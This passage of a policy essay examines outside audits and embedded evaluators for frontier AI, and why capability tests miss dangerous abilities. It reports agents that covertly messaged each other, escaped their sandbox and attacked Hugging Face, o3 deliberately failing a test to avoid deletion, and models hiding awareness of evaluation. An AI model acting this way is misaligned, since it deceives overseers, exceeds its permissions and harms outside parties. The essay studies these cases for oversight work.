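| Level | Duration | Main access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters off if needed; some internal information | Possible, with early pilots done |
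| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some access to the model's internals; training logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

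Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. Level 1 could suit a cyber threshold, where auditors can learn much by testing the model. It would probably not be enough for OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, because evidence about the pace of research comes from company records and conversations with staff, which auditors get at level 2. Even a level 2 audit would be better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

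An adverse finding would fire a trigger only if a law or the company's framework attached that consequence to it. The company would have a chance to correct factual errors and fix problems before publication. The auditors would then give a full report to executives and the board, and in some cases to regulators, with a shortened version for the public. Customers, investors and insurers could put considerable pressure on the company by acting on the report, and governments could add to it by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy.

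Fixing problems before publication also works better for some findings than others. A company can repair a weak safeguard and ask the auditors to look again. But if auditors find that the model has a dangerous ability, there may be nothing to repair, and the company's only useful response may be the safeguards or halt that the threshold requires.

Under the proposal, findings would lapse automatically when their main assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. This would suit a trigger well, because a company could not keep relying on an old finding that it was below a threshold.

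Existing frameworks promise little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the practice, 25 percent means it addresses the practice partially and with little detail, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard. Two researchers made the first assessments, one for governance and the other for the remaining criteria, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

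No company scored above 25 percent for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored 50 percent and OpenAI 25 percent for letting outsiders repeat the evaluations, and both left the decision to the company. All twelve companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The companies did better on external audits, where G42 scored 90 percent and Anthropic 75 percent, but Anthropic's audits checked whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

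The scores cover only written promises, and a company may involve outsiders more than its framework requires, as OpenAI does when it names outside testers for biology and cybersecurity. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that is no longer in force. Still, it is hard to attribute all twelve companies' zeros on independent reporting to strict scoring, because any mention of the practice would have earned some credit.

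### Three ways to give an outsider authority

Proposals for independent determinations can involve quite different arrangements. The LessWrong post calls for the most far-reaching one, in which the outside body makes every determination and the company only supplies evidence. Under a fire-only override, the company's determination would stand unless the outside body fired the trigger. Under a consent rule, the company could not declare a model below the threshold until the outside body agreed.

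| Situation | Outside body decides | Fire-only override | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finds the model below; outside body finds it above | Trigger fires | Trigger fires | Trigger fires |
| Company finds the model above; outside body finds it below | Trigger does not fire | Trigger fires | Trigger fires |
| Company finds the model below; outside body has not decided | No determination yet | Trigger does not fire | Company must treat the model as above |

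The fire-only override and the consent rule give the same result whenever both sides have reached a view. They differ while the outside body is still working, which could be much of the time if models arrive quickly and audits take months. A fire-only override rewards a company for giving access late, because its own finding stands in the meantime. A consent rule gives the company a strong incentive to cooperate, but an understaffed or timid body could delay a harmless model by not answering. A deadline would limit this delay. If the company had handed over everything requested and received no reply in, say, 60 days, it could go ahead, and the outside body could still fire the trigger later.

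An outside body can clear a model that the company considers dangerous only if the body makes every determination. The company could still add safeguards voluntarily, but its safety staff may be the ones who think the model has crossed the threshold, and managers who want to release it could then use the outside finding against them. Anyone mainly worried about misses therefore has a good reason to prefer one of the other two arrangements.

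A consent rule must also specify when the company has to ask for consent. For a cyber or weapons threshold, the release of a model is an obvious time. For a self-improvement threshold, the outside body would have to renew its consent at fixed intervals, because research can speed up inside a company for months without a release.

None of the three would be enough for OpenAI's Critical threshold as the 2025 framework words it. An outside body could start the halt, but the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself judges adequate. OpenAI could also use the clause about competitors' unsafe releases to lower the safeguards it requires. Unless the outside body had some say in when the halt ends, its decision to start one might change very little.

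### Errors, costs and inside knowledge

An outside assessor may set the wrong tests, misread a result or get less out of a model than the company's engineers can. Supporters reply that companies make these kinds of mistakes too, and that a second assessor is useful as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. Under a fire-only override, an assessor that wrongly judges a model safe changes nothing, unless the company has become less careful because someone else is checking. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the error rates of both the assessor and the company.

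The consequence could also depend on the quality of the evidence. A finding from a short audit might require only further tests, while a halt would need a longer audit and written reasons that the company could answer. This would reduce the damage from a mistaken finding but slow the response to a correct one.

The complaint that assessors don't bear the losses from a halt is harder to answer. If an assessor fails to fire a trigger and a catastrophe follows, everyone will know. If it halts a harmless model, the company loses money and the public loses whatever the model would have been good for, but few people will blame the assessor. Its incentives therefore favor caution, much as the company's favor release. Supporters can reply that the company already represents the case for going ahead, and that somebody should represent the people who would be harmed. That justifies giving an outsider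 a voice, and perhaps the power to fire the trigger, but the outsider may still strike the wrong balance, so any halt should at least be reviewed early.

How much a halt sets a company back also depends on whether its competitors have to stop. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones may pay for them and fall behind while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. A halt that bound only one company would make both problems worse, which is another reason for a law that covers every leading developer.

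Company staff also know more about the model than outsiders do. They trained it, have seen successes and failures that no report records, and can run an experiment the same afternoon. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that most outside evaluators get only the access that an ordinary user has. It also expresses doubt that governments can build enough expertise fast enough to do most of the auditing themselves, which is one reason it favors private auditors under public supervision.

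Better access would close part of this gap, and an outside body that works with several companies can learn things that no single company knows. It can also decide well without knowing more than the staff, because it can question them, ask for further experiments, and treat an unexplained result as a reason not to clear the model. This works only if staff can speak freely and the company cannot choose which of them the outside body meets. For self-improvement, nearly all the evidence is inside the company, so an outside body without such access would mostly repeat the company's own conclusion.

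## The case for outside review that informs but does not decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside assessors much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. At both companies the assessors write reports, but the company still decides whether a model has reached a threshold and what to do about it.

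One argument for this arrangement is that whoever is responsible for the result should make the decision. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more outside scrutiny than Huang does. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as also wanting companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. If an outside body decided, the company could try to shift the blame by saying it had only followed a ruling.

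### From test scores to arguments

The other argument concerns evidence. Developers used to justify releasing a model mainly by showing that it was too weak to do much harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how this reasoning was becoming harder to defend. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79 percent that human experts reached with internet access.

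A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the developer needs another reason to believe the model is safe. That reason is usually the safeguards, and no single score can show that they will hold. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* looked at 19 tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models could increasingly distinguish between the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake.

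A safety case brings these different kinds of evidence into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This reverses the default under a trigger, where the company carries on unless the trigger fires, even if a poor test is the only reason it didn't. A company that has to make a safety case needs a positive reason to carry on, and a reviewer can point to the gap that a poor test leaves in its argument.

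OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives an idea of how a reviewer might test such an argument. OpenAI describes the outside assessments as complementing its own safety cases for models in training and internal use. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will assess in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They all concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

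- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use means little if OpenAI could not have detected an attempt, so evidence against the last claim would also weaken the one before it. A threshold on a single test score cannot capture this dependence. Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

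The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also reflects the difference between an assessor and a sensor. It separates confirming a developer's own work from robustness assessment with outside methods. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, argues that the two need very different skills. Its author suspects that, once the risks are serious, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest.

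### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets out its argument in periodic risk reports. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*. It deals with misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. For each danger, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they behave, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It also estimates how much its models add to the risk other developers already pose.

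The report covers a model that Anthropic intends only for internal use and describes as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. A trigger tied to public releases could miss such a model. However, cyberattacks are not among the core dangers, which Mowshowitz finds odd.

The chapter on misalignment shows how the argument fits together. Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. It divides the unknown kinds again into pervasive misalignment, which occurs across so many situations that testing should reveal it, and context-dependent misalignment, which occurs in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is then a product of three factors:

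risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left after safeguards

Adding up the kinds gives the total. The equation is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, and he doubts that anyone can measure what goes into it. Anthropic supports its rating with claims in words:

| Kind of misalignment | How serious is the risk before safeguards? | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
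|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic also claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving readable traces or hiding what an action is for. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. This admission helps a reviewer see where the argument is most vulnerable. The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests, and Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities during them. He grants that one line of evidence is somewhat reassuring on this point.

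### How outsiders review the reports

METR's review of part of the February 2026 report illustrates the procedure. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It gave METR additional non-public material. In May, METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the rigour of the analysis, among other things. METR published its original review together with an updated one and an appendix explaining the differences.

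That verdict does not mean that the risk was high, because a poor argument can still have a true conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's review of a later risk report questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Someone who only read off a measurement could not give that answer. But such an answer also gives the company more discretion, because it can accept the criticism of its method and keep its conclusion.

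The procedure is slow. METR's *Updates* list reviews of two chapters of the August report, on October 20 and November 5, which was 14 and 16 weeks after the last date the report covered. In the meantime, METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release in September. A review this late can improve the next risk report, but it comes after the company has made many of the decisions it could have informed. METR still thinks regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of a single model on release (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

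Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The reviews that took place depended on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate, and the company has responded to some of them publicly. When METR published its November findings on the speed of the company's research, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day that many matched his own conclusions, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

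### Why Amodei wants evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who works from documents can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but not whether the company left something out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared its drafts both with and without redactions. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it did not expect its methods to withstand a developer that set out to game the review.

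In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei makes a similar point about Anthropic's own reports. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei argues that developers should slow how fast they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He says he changed his mind about this because AI has started to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

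Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every leading developer would have embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because the later promises would be worth little if nobody could check them. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that they can check a company's actual practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

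Anthropic's October update set conditions for outside review. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to be aligned. They must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Their access should include training and safeguards, and they must be free to publish. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

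Both the essay and the update compare this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The two arrangements differ in power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR's team can tell Anthropic and the public if it finds something alarming. The comparison therefore supports giving somebody authority over the company as much as it supports embedding people in it.

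### What METR asks for

On October 14, 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. As CNA reports them, these terms would not give METR a say in whether a model has reached a threshold, and METR has not made that a condition of its work.

METR's other statements fit this view. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set a goal of working with AI companies to regularly assess whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It tried this in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from AI agents working inside their businesses. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI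 systems?* describes METR's mission as helping companies, policymakers and the public make better decisions. In *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, also describes its job as giving decision-makers better information.

An assessor has practical reasons to want only an advisory role. METR needs these companies' permission to review them, and they would probably be warier of an assessor that could halt their work. A finding with no automatic consequence is also easier to publish candidly, because the company has less to lose from it. METR could still support giving the decision to someone outside the company. A government, for example, could hold that power and use METR's reports as evidence.

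### Whether anyone acts on a disagreement

A published disagreement changes nothing unless somebody acts on it, and a company making a long argument has many ways to accept a criticism and carry on. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but keeps its conclusions. For example, the argument emphasizes the difference between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, although he reads Anthropic as conceding in its own definitions that the difference may not matter much. Anthropic also expects to notice if its models go badly wrong. Yet models in one of its evaluations had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

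A company is sometimes right to leave its conclusion unchanged after a valid objection, because the objection may be too small to matter. Anthropic's claims pointed to a "very low" risk from misalignment, and it settled on "low" because of the uncertainty. But readers cannot easily tell whether Anthropic set an objection aside for being minor or for being inconvenient. Anthropic could help by stating in each report which findings would change its rating and what it would then do. That would restore part of what a trigger provides, without tying the decision to a single score.

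Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic reveals a lot in them that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. A fixed rule would miss that dangerous model. He would still like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

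The usual reply is that other people will apply the pressure. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* said that without binding rules, transparency is the only viable check on AI companies. Amodei has more faith in publicity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

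This is the account of a chief executive defending his own strategy, but the example of embedded evaluators gives it some support. On the day Amodei made his commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mowshowitz judges that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that promise because they do not give the assessors employee-level access. Publicity seems to work best on things outsiders can easily compare, such as whether a company admits evaluators at all. It seems to work less well on detailed criticism, since few recruits will turn down a job because METR found one chapter of a risk report poorly argued.

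Investors have a strong interest in a company's future, and Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever when METR's November findings came out. But the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which an investor may well see as good news. Investors also have little reason to count harm that the company will never have to pay for. Liability could make the company pay for more of that harm, since a victim could cite a published warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

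Even readers who want to respond to an outside review may not have enough information. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed one of its own thresholds, but her judgment did not bind the company.

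Regulators can require more of a company than investors or recruits can, but mainly where the law gives them something to enforce. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for California's law, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that it contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defends both this framework and the rewriting of Anthropic's main policy as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for California and the European Union, and reserved its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Reviewers may therefore find a serious fault in a company's voluntary policy that no regulator can correct.

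Governments can also step in without such a law. Shakeel Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, after similar worries about cyberattacks had held up Anthropic's Fable. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. Without one, companies cannot know which faults they have to fix, nor can assessors tell which findings would lead officials to act.

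Amodei does not want the company's decision to be final either. In June he called for the government to have the power to block releases, and in November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Under such a law, an assessor's report would reach an official who could overrule the company. The strength of that check would depend largely on how hard the power was to use. Calvin objects that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress set an enormously high bar for blocking a model, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

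## How evaluation-based triggers miss dangerous capabilities

The power to overrule a company's tests is needed only if those tests sometimes miss a dangerous capability. How often they do is unknown, because counting the misses would require a reliable way to find out what each model can do, and companies would already be using such a method as their indicator. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases.

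Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails a task may still be able to do it if it was tested poorly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper bound, but a company needs an upper bound to show that its model is below a threshold. They make an exception for misuse by people, where testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers would. They think this is possible in principle but very unlikely with current tests.

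### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

A model's test score depends partly on the software around it, the number of attempts it gets and how long it is allowed to reason. In a 2024 example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one kind of software flaw in a standard test. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A trigger set at 50 percent would have been reached only in the second test.

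Good elicitation takes time, and testers often have little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities before its release. Independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. It may not have missed anything, but the experiments it had no time to run provide no evidence that the model is safe.

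A model's test performance also depends on how much reasoning it does, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for different amounts of reasoning instead of a single score. The agents (models acting on their own with software tools) that did most to cause the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A test that allowed less might have made the same model look much weaker.

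Saturation is also common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly or very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43 percent. These were general benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities, so the figures show only how quickly tests saturate.

A company can miss a dangerous capability if it moves from a saturated test to a harder one and is reassured by a low score there, even though a near-perfect score on the old test is a reason to fire the trigger. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, nearly saturated Google's old hacking challenges but solved none of the new ones. If the new challenges are harder than the attacks the threshold describes, a model could fail them all and still be over the threshold. METR's time horizon has a related problem, since it becomes unreliable above 16 hours.

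### Untested threats and unrealistic tests

Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. During its cyber tests in July 2026, OpenAI expected its agents to work separately, but the agents found ways to communicate and pooled their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this took their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". A score for one agent working alone doesn't measure what such a group can do.

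OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved in the incident, and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. This evidence was already in the records, but OpenAI found it using monitoring improved after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also wrote a new test of how readily a model breaks into the systems around it during a cyber evaluation. An outside team might not have thought of that test any sooner.

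Even a test of the right danger may not resemble real use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found flaws and parts of an attack but didn't produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold, while warning that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". Browsers are among the most carefully defended software, and a real company may have weaker points that a browser test leaves out, such as passwords left in public view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details of that kind.

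In the new test, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the software and instructions that it uses in ChatGPT. Although this measured behaviour rather than ability, it means that a result from one setting may be badly wrong for another. The right setting depends on the threat, since someone who stole the model, for example, would not add ChatGPT's instructions.

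### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a case from joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and told it in a note that they would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score. A trigger tied to that score would have missed the model's capability. However, the researchers had supplied the motive, so the case shows that a model can do this but not how often it would do so unprompted.

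In their 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI also reported that the share of test runs in which the model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over the course of training. These were tests for covert misbehaviour, so the figures do not show that scores on tests of dangerous capabilities fell. Because the figures count only what the model wrote down, the true rate of evaluation awareness may have been higher, and some of the rise may have come from the model commenting more on its situation rather than becoming more aware of it.

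A model's written reasoning may not show whether it knows it is being tested. O'Brien cites later figures from UK AI Security Institute tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so anyone who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that its awareness was falling.

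*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and finds that the results barely correlate. For example, a model can be good at telling tests from real use without being especially sensitive to whether a request looks like a safety test. A single rate can therefore mislead, and a 20 percent rate from one method can't be compared with an 80 percent rate from another.

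Models' awareness of being tested is clearer than its effect on their results. *SayDo* (2026) gave hazardous tasks to models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to refuse. In one episode, a model concluded that it was probably in a test, noted that refusing might be the correct response, and carried out the instruction anyway.

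Most of this evidence concerns behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) is particularly worried about tests for deception, where a deceptive model that knows it is being tested could appear honest. To make a capability trigger miss, a model would have to hide an ability, and it would need a reason to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. If he is right, a model is unlikely to underperform as part of a long-term plan, though it might still do so for a more immediate reason, as o3 did.

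Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model try harder. In July, many of OpenAI's agents knew they were in a cyber test and kept working long after they had found the answer because they were trying to satisfy the test's grader. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic than Mallen and has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching or controlling them. For now, though, there is stronger evidence that capability tests miss capabilities because of poor elicitation than that models are deliberately failing the tests.

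### Tests that come after internal use

Companies run a model many times before release, first in training and then in research. A trigger that depends on pre-release tests can come too late to prevent harm the model does during that time. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training and internal use could themselves lead to a loss of control.

OpenAI's agents began getting around restrictions well before the July tests. On May 12, during training, one agent left an unauthorised message for others. By May 26, agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it. The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on July 19, 68 days after the first message.

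The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, so a trigger tied to release would never have applied to it. OpenAI's safeguards during development depend on the company rating a model Critical, or predicting that it will become Critical, while the model is still changing.

Testing is also a form of internal use, and it can be dangerous. OpenAI switched off some safeguards in its cyber tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Better elicitation makes the tests less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also means running a more dangerous system, which the company has to contain before it knows how capable the system is.

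### What the 2026 incidents show about the trigger

The July events involved several models, and OpenAI had published a rating for only one of them when they began.

| Model | Part in the events | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face | High, in the system card of July 9 |
| Internal research model | Most of the attack on Hugging Face | No separate rating in OpenAI's account |
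| Internal model from Astra's family | Took control of some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 | No separate rating in OpenAI's account |

Sol's High rating did trigger stronger safeguards on the public version, but OpenAI did not use all of them in its internal tests. OpenAI says that if its monitoring of models' reasoning had covered those tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The rating itself would not have made the isolated test environment more secure.

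OpenAI also had warnings that did not depend on any capability threshold. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led investigators to agents misusing an internal system, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

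So the immediate failure was in containment, monitoring and response. It is harder to say whether a capability trigger also failed. The July 9 system card stated that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The two statements are compatible because Sol played the smaller part. One Sol agent reached a Hugging Face server by repeating an intrusion that another agent had worked out, but its attempts to get much further failed.

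The research model is the more likely case of a missed dangerous capability. Its agents were given only a test to solve and attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, which comes close to the kind of self-directed attack that OpenAI's Critical level describes. However, they worked as a large group and used leaked login details, and it is debatable how hardened Hugging Face was. OpenAI has not explained how it weighed this model's role in the attack when it rated its previous models High.

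Hugging Face, an outside source, gave the first public warning when it disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on July 20. Until that link was public, nobody outside OpenAI could have used the attack as evidence about a particular model. In its first statement on its part in the attack, OpenAI said it would take the results of its review to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. The capability determination was therefore still OpenAI's to make, even though an outside party had detected the capability.

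Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests, but the main lesson is again about containment. The hacking is even harder to count as a missed trigger because the company's August risk report did not treat cyberattacks as a core danger, so it is unclear which threshold was crossed, if any.

### Triggers that fire when a company cannot rule out danger

A partial fix is to activate the trigger whenever tests can't show that the model is below the threshold. As with a safety case, the company then bears the burden of proof, and a weak test is a reason not to release the model without safeguards.

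Companies have several times taken precautions without definitive evidence that a model had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of precaution among the notable developments of 2025, and reports that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

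OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest level, Critical, when it warned about Astra in August 2026. By the end of the month, the company required monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they used tools, including in ordinary internal work. In September it rated Astra Critical, which supported the precaution.

This approach helps when a company has an obvious reason to doubt its evaluation, such as testers having had too little time or models having saturated the test. It helps much less when nobody has thought of the threat, or when a model has hidden its ability well enough to make the testers confident. It also does not help if the company applies the safeguards only to the released product and the danger arises in a laboratory.

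OpenAI still decides how much doubt is enough to treat a model as possibly Critical. It acknowledged that its tests could not capture every use of GPT-5.6 Sol and responded with stronger safeguards and a gradual release, but still found that the model did not reach Critical. With Astra, it decided that its doubts were enough. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since Astra was more capable and OpenAI had learned from what happened in July. But no published rule would let an outsider work out that Astra should be treated as possibly Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol should not.

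If "cannot rule out" were taken literally, every trigger would fire for every advanced model, because no test can completely exclude a dangerous ability. In practice, somebody has to decide which possibilities are serious enough to count, and the cost of the safeguards is likely to influence that decision.

### Evidence that tests can overstate danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models had matched or beaten experts on written biology questions, which was one reason for the precautions taken in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomized trial to test whether such models also help beginners in a laboratory.

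The study's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, in that order. Together, these tasks stand in for the skills needed to make a dangerous virus.

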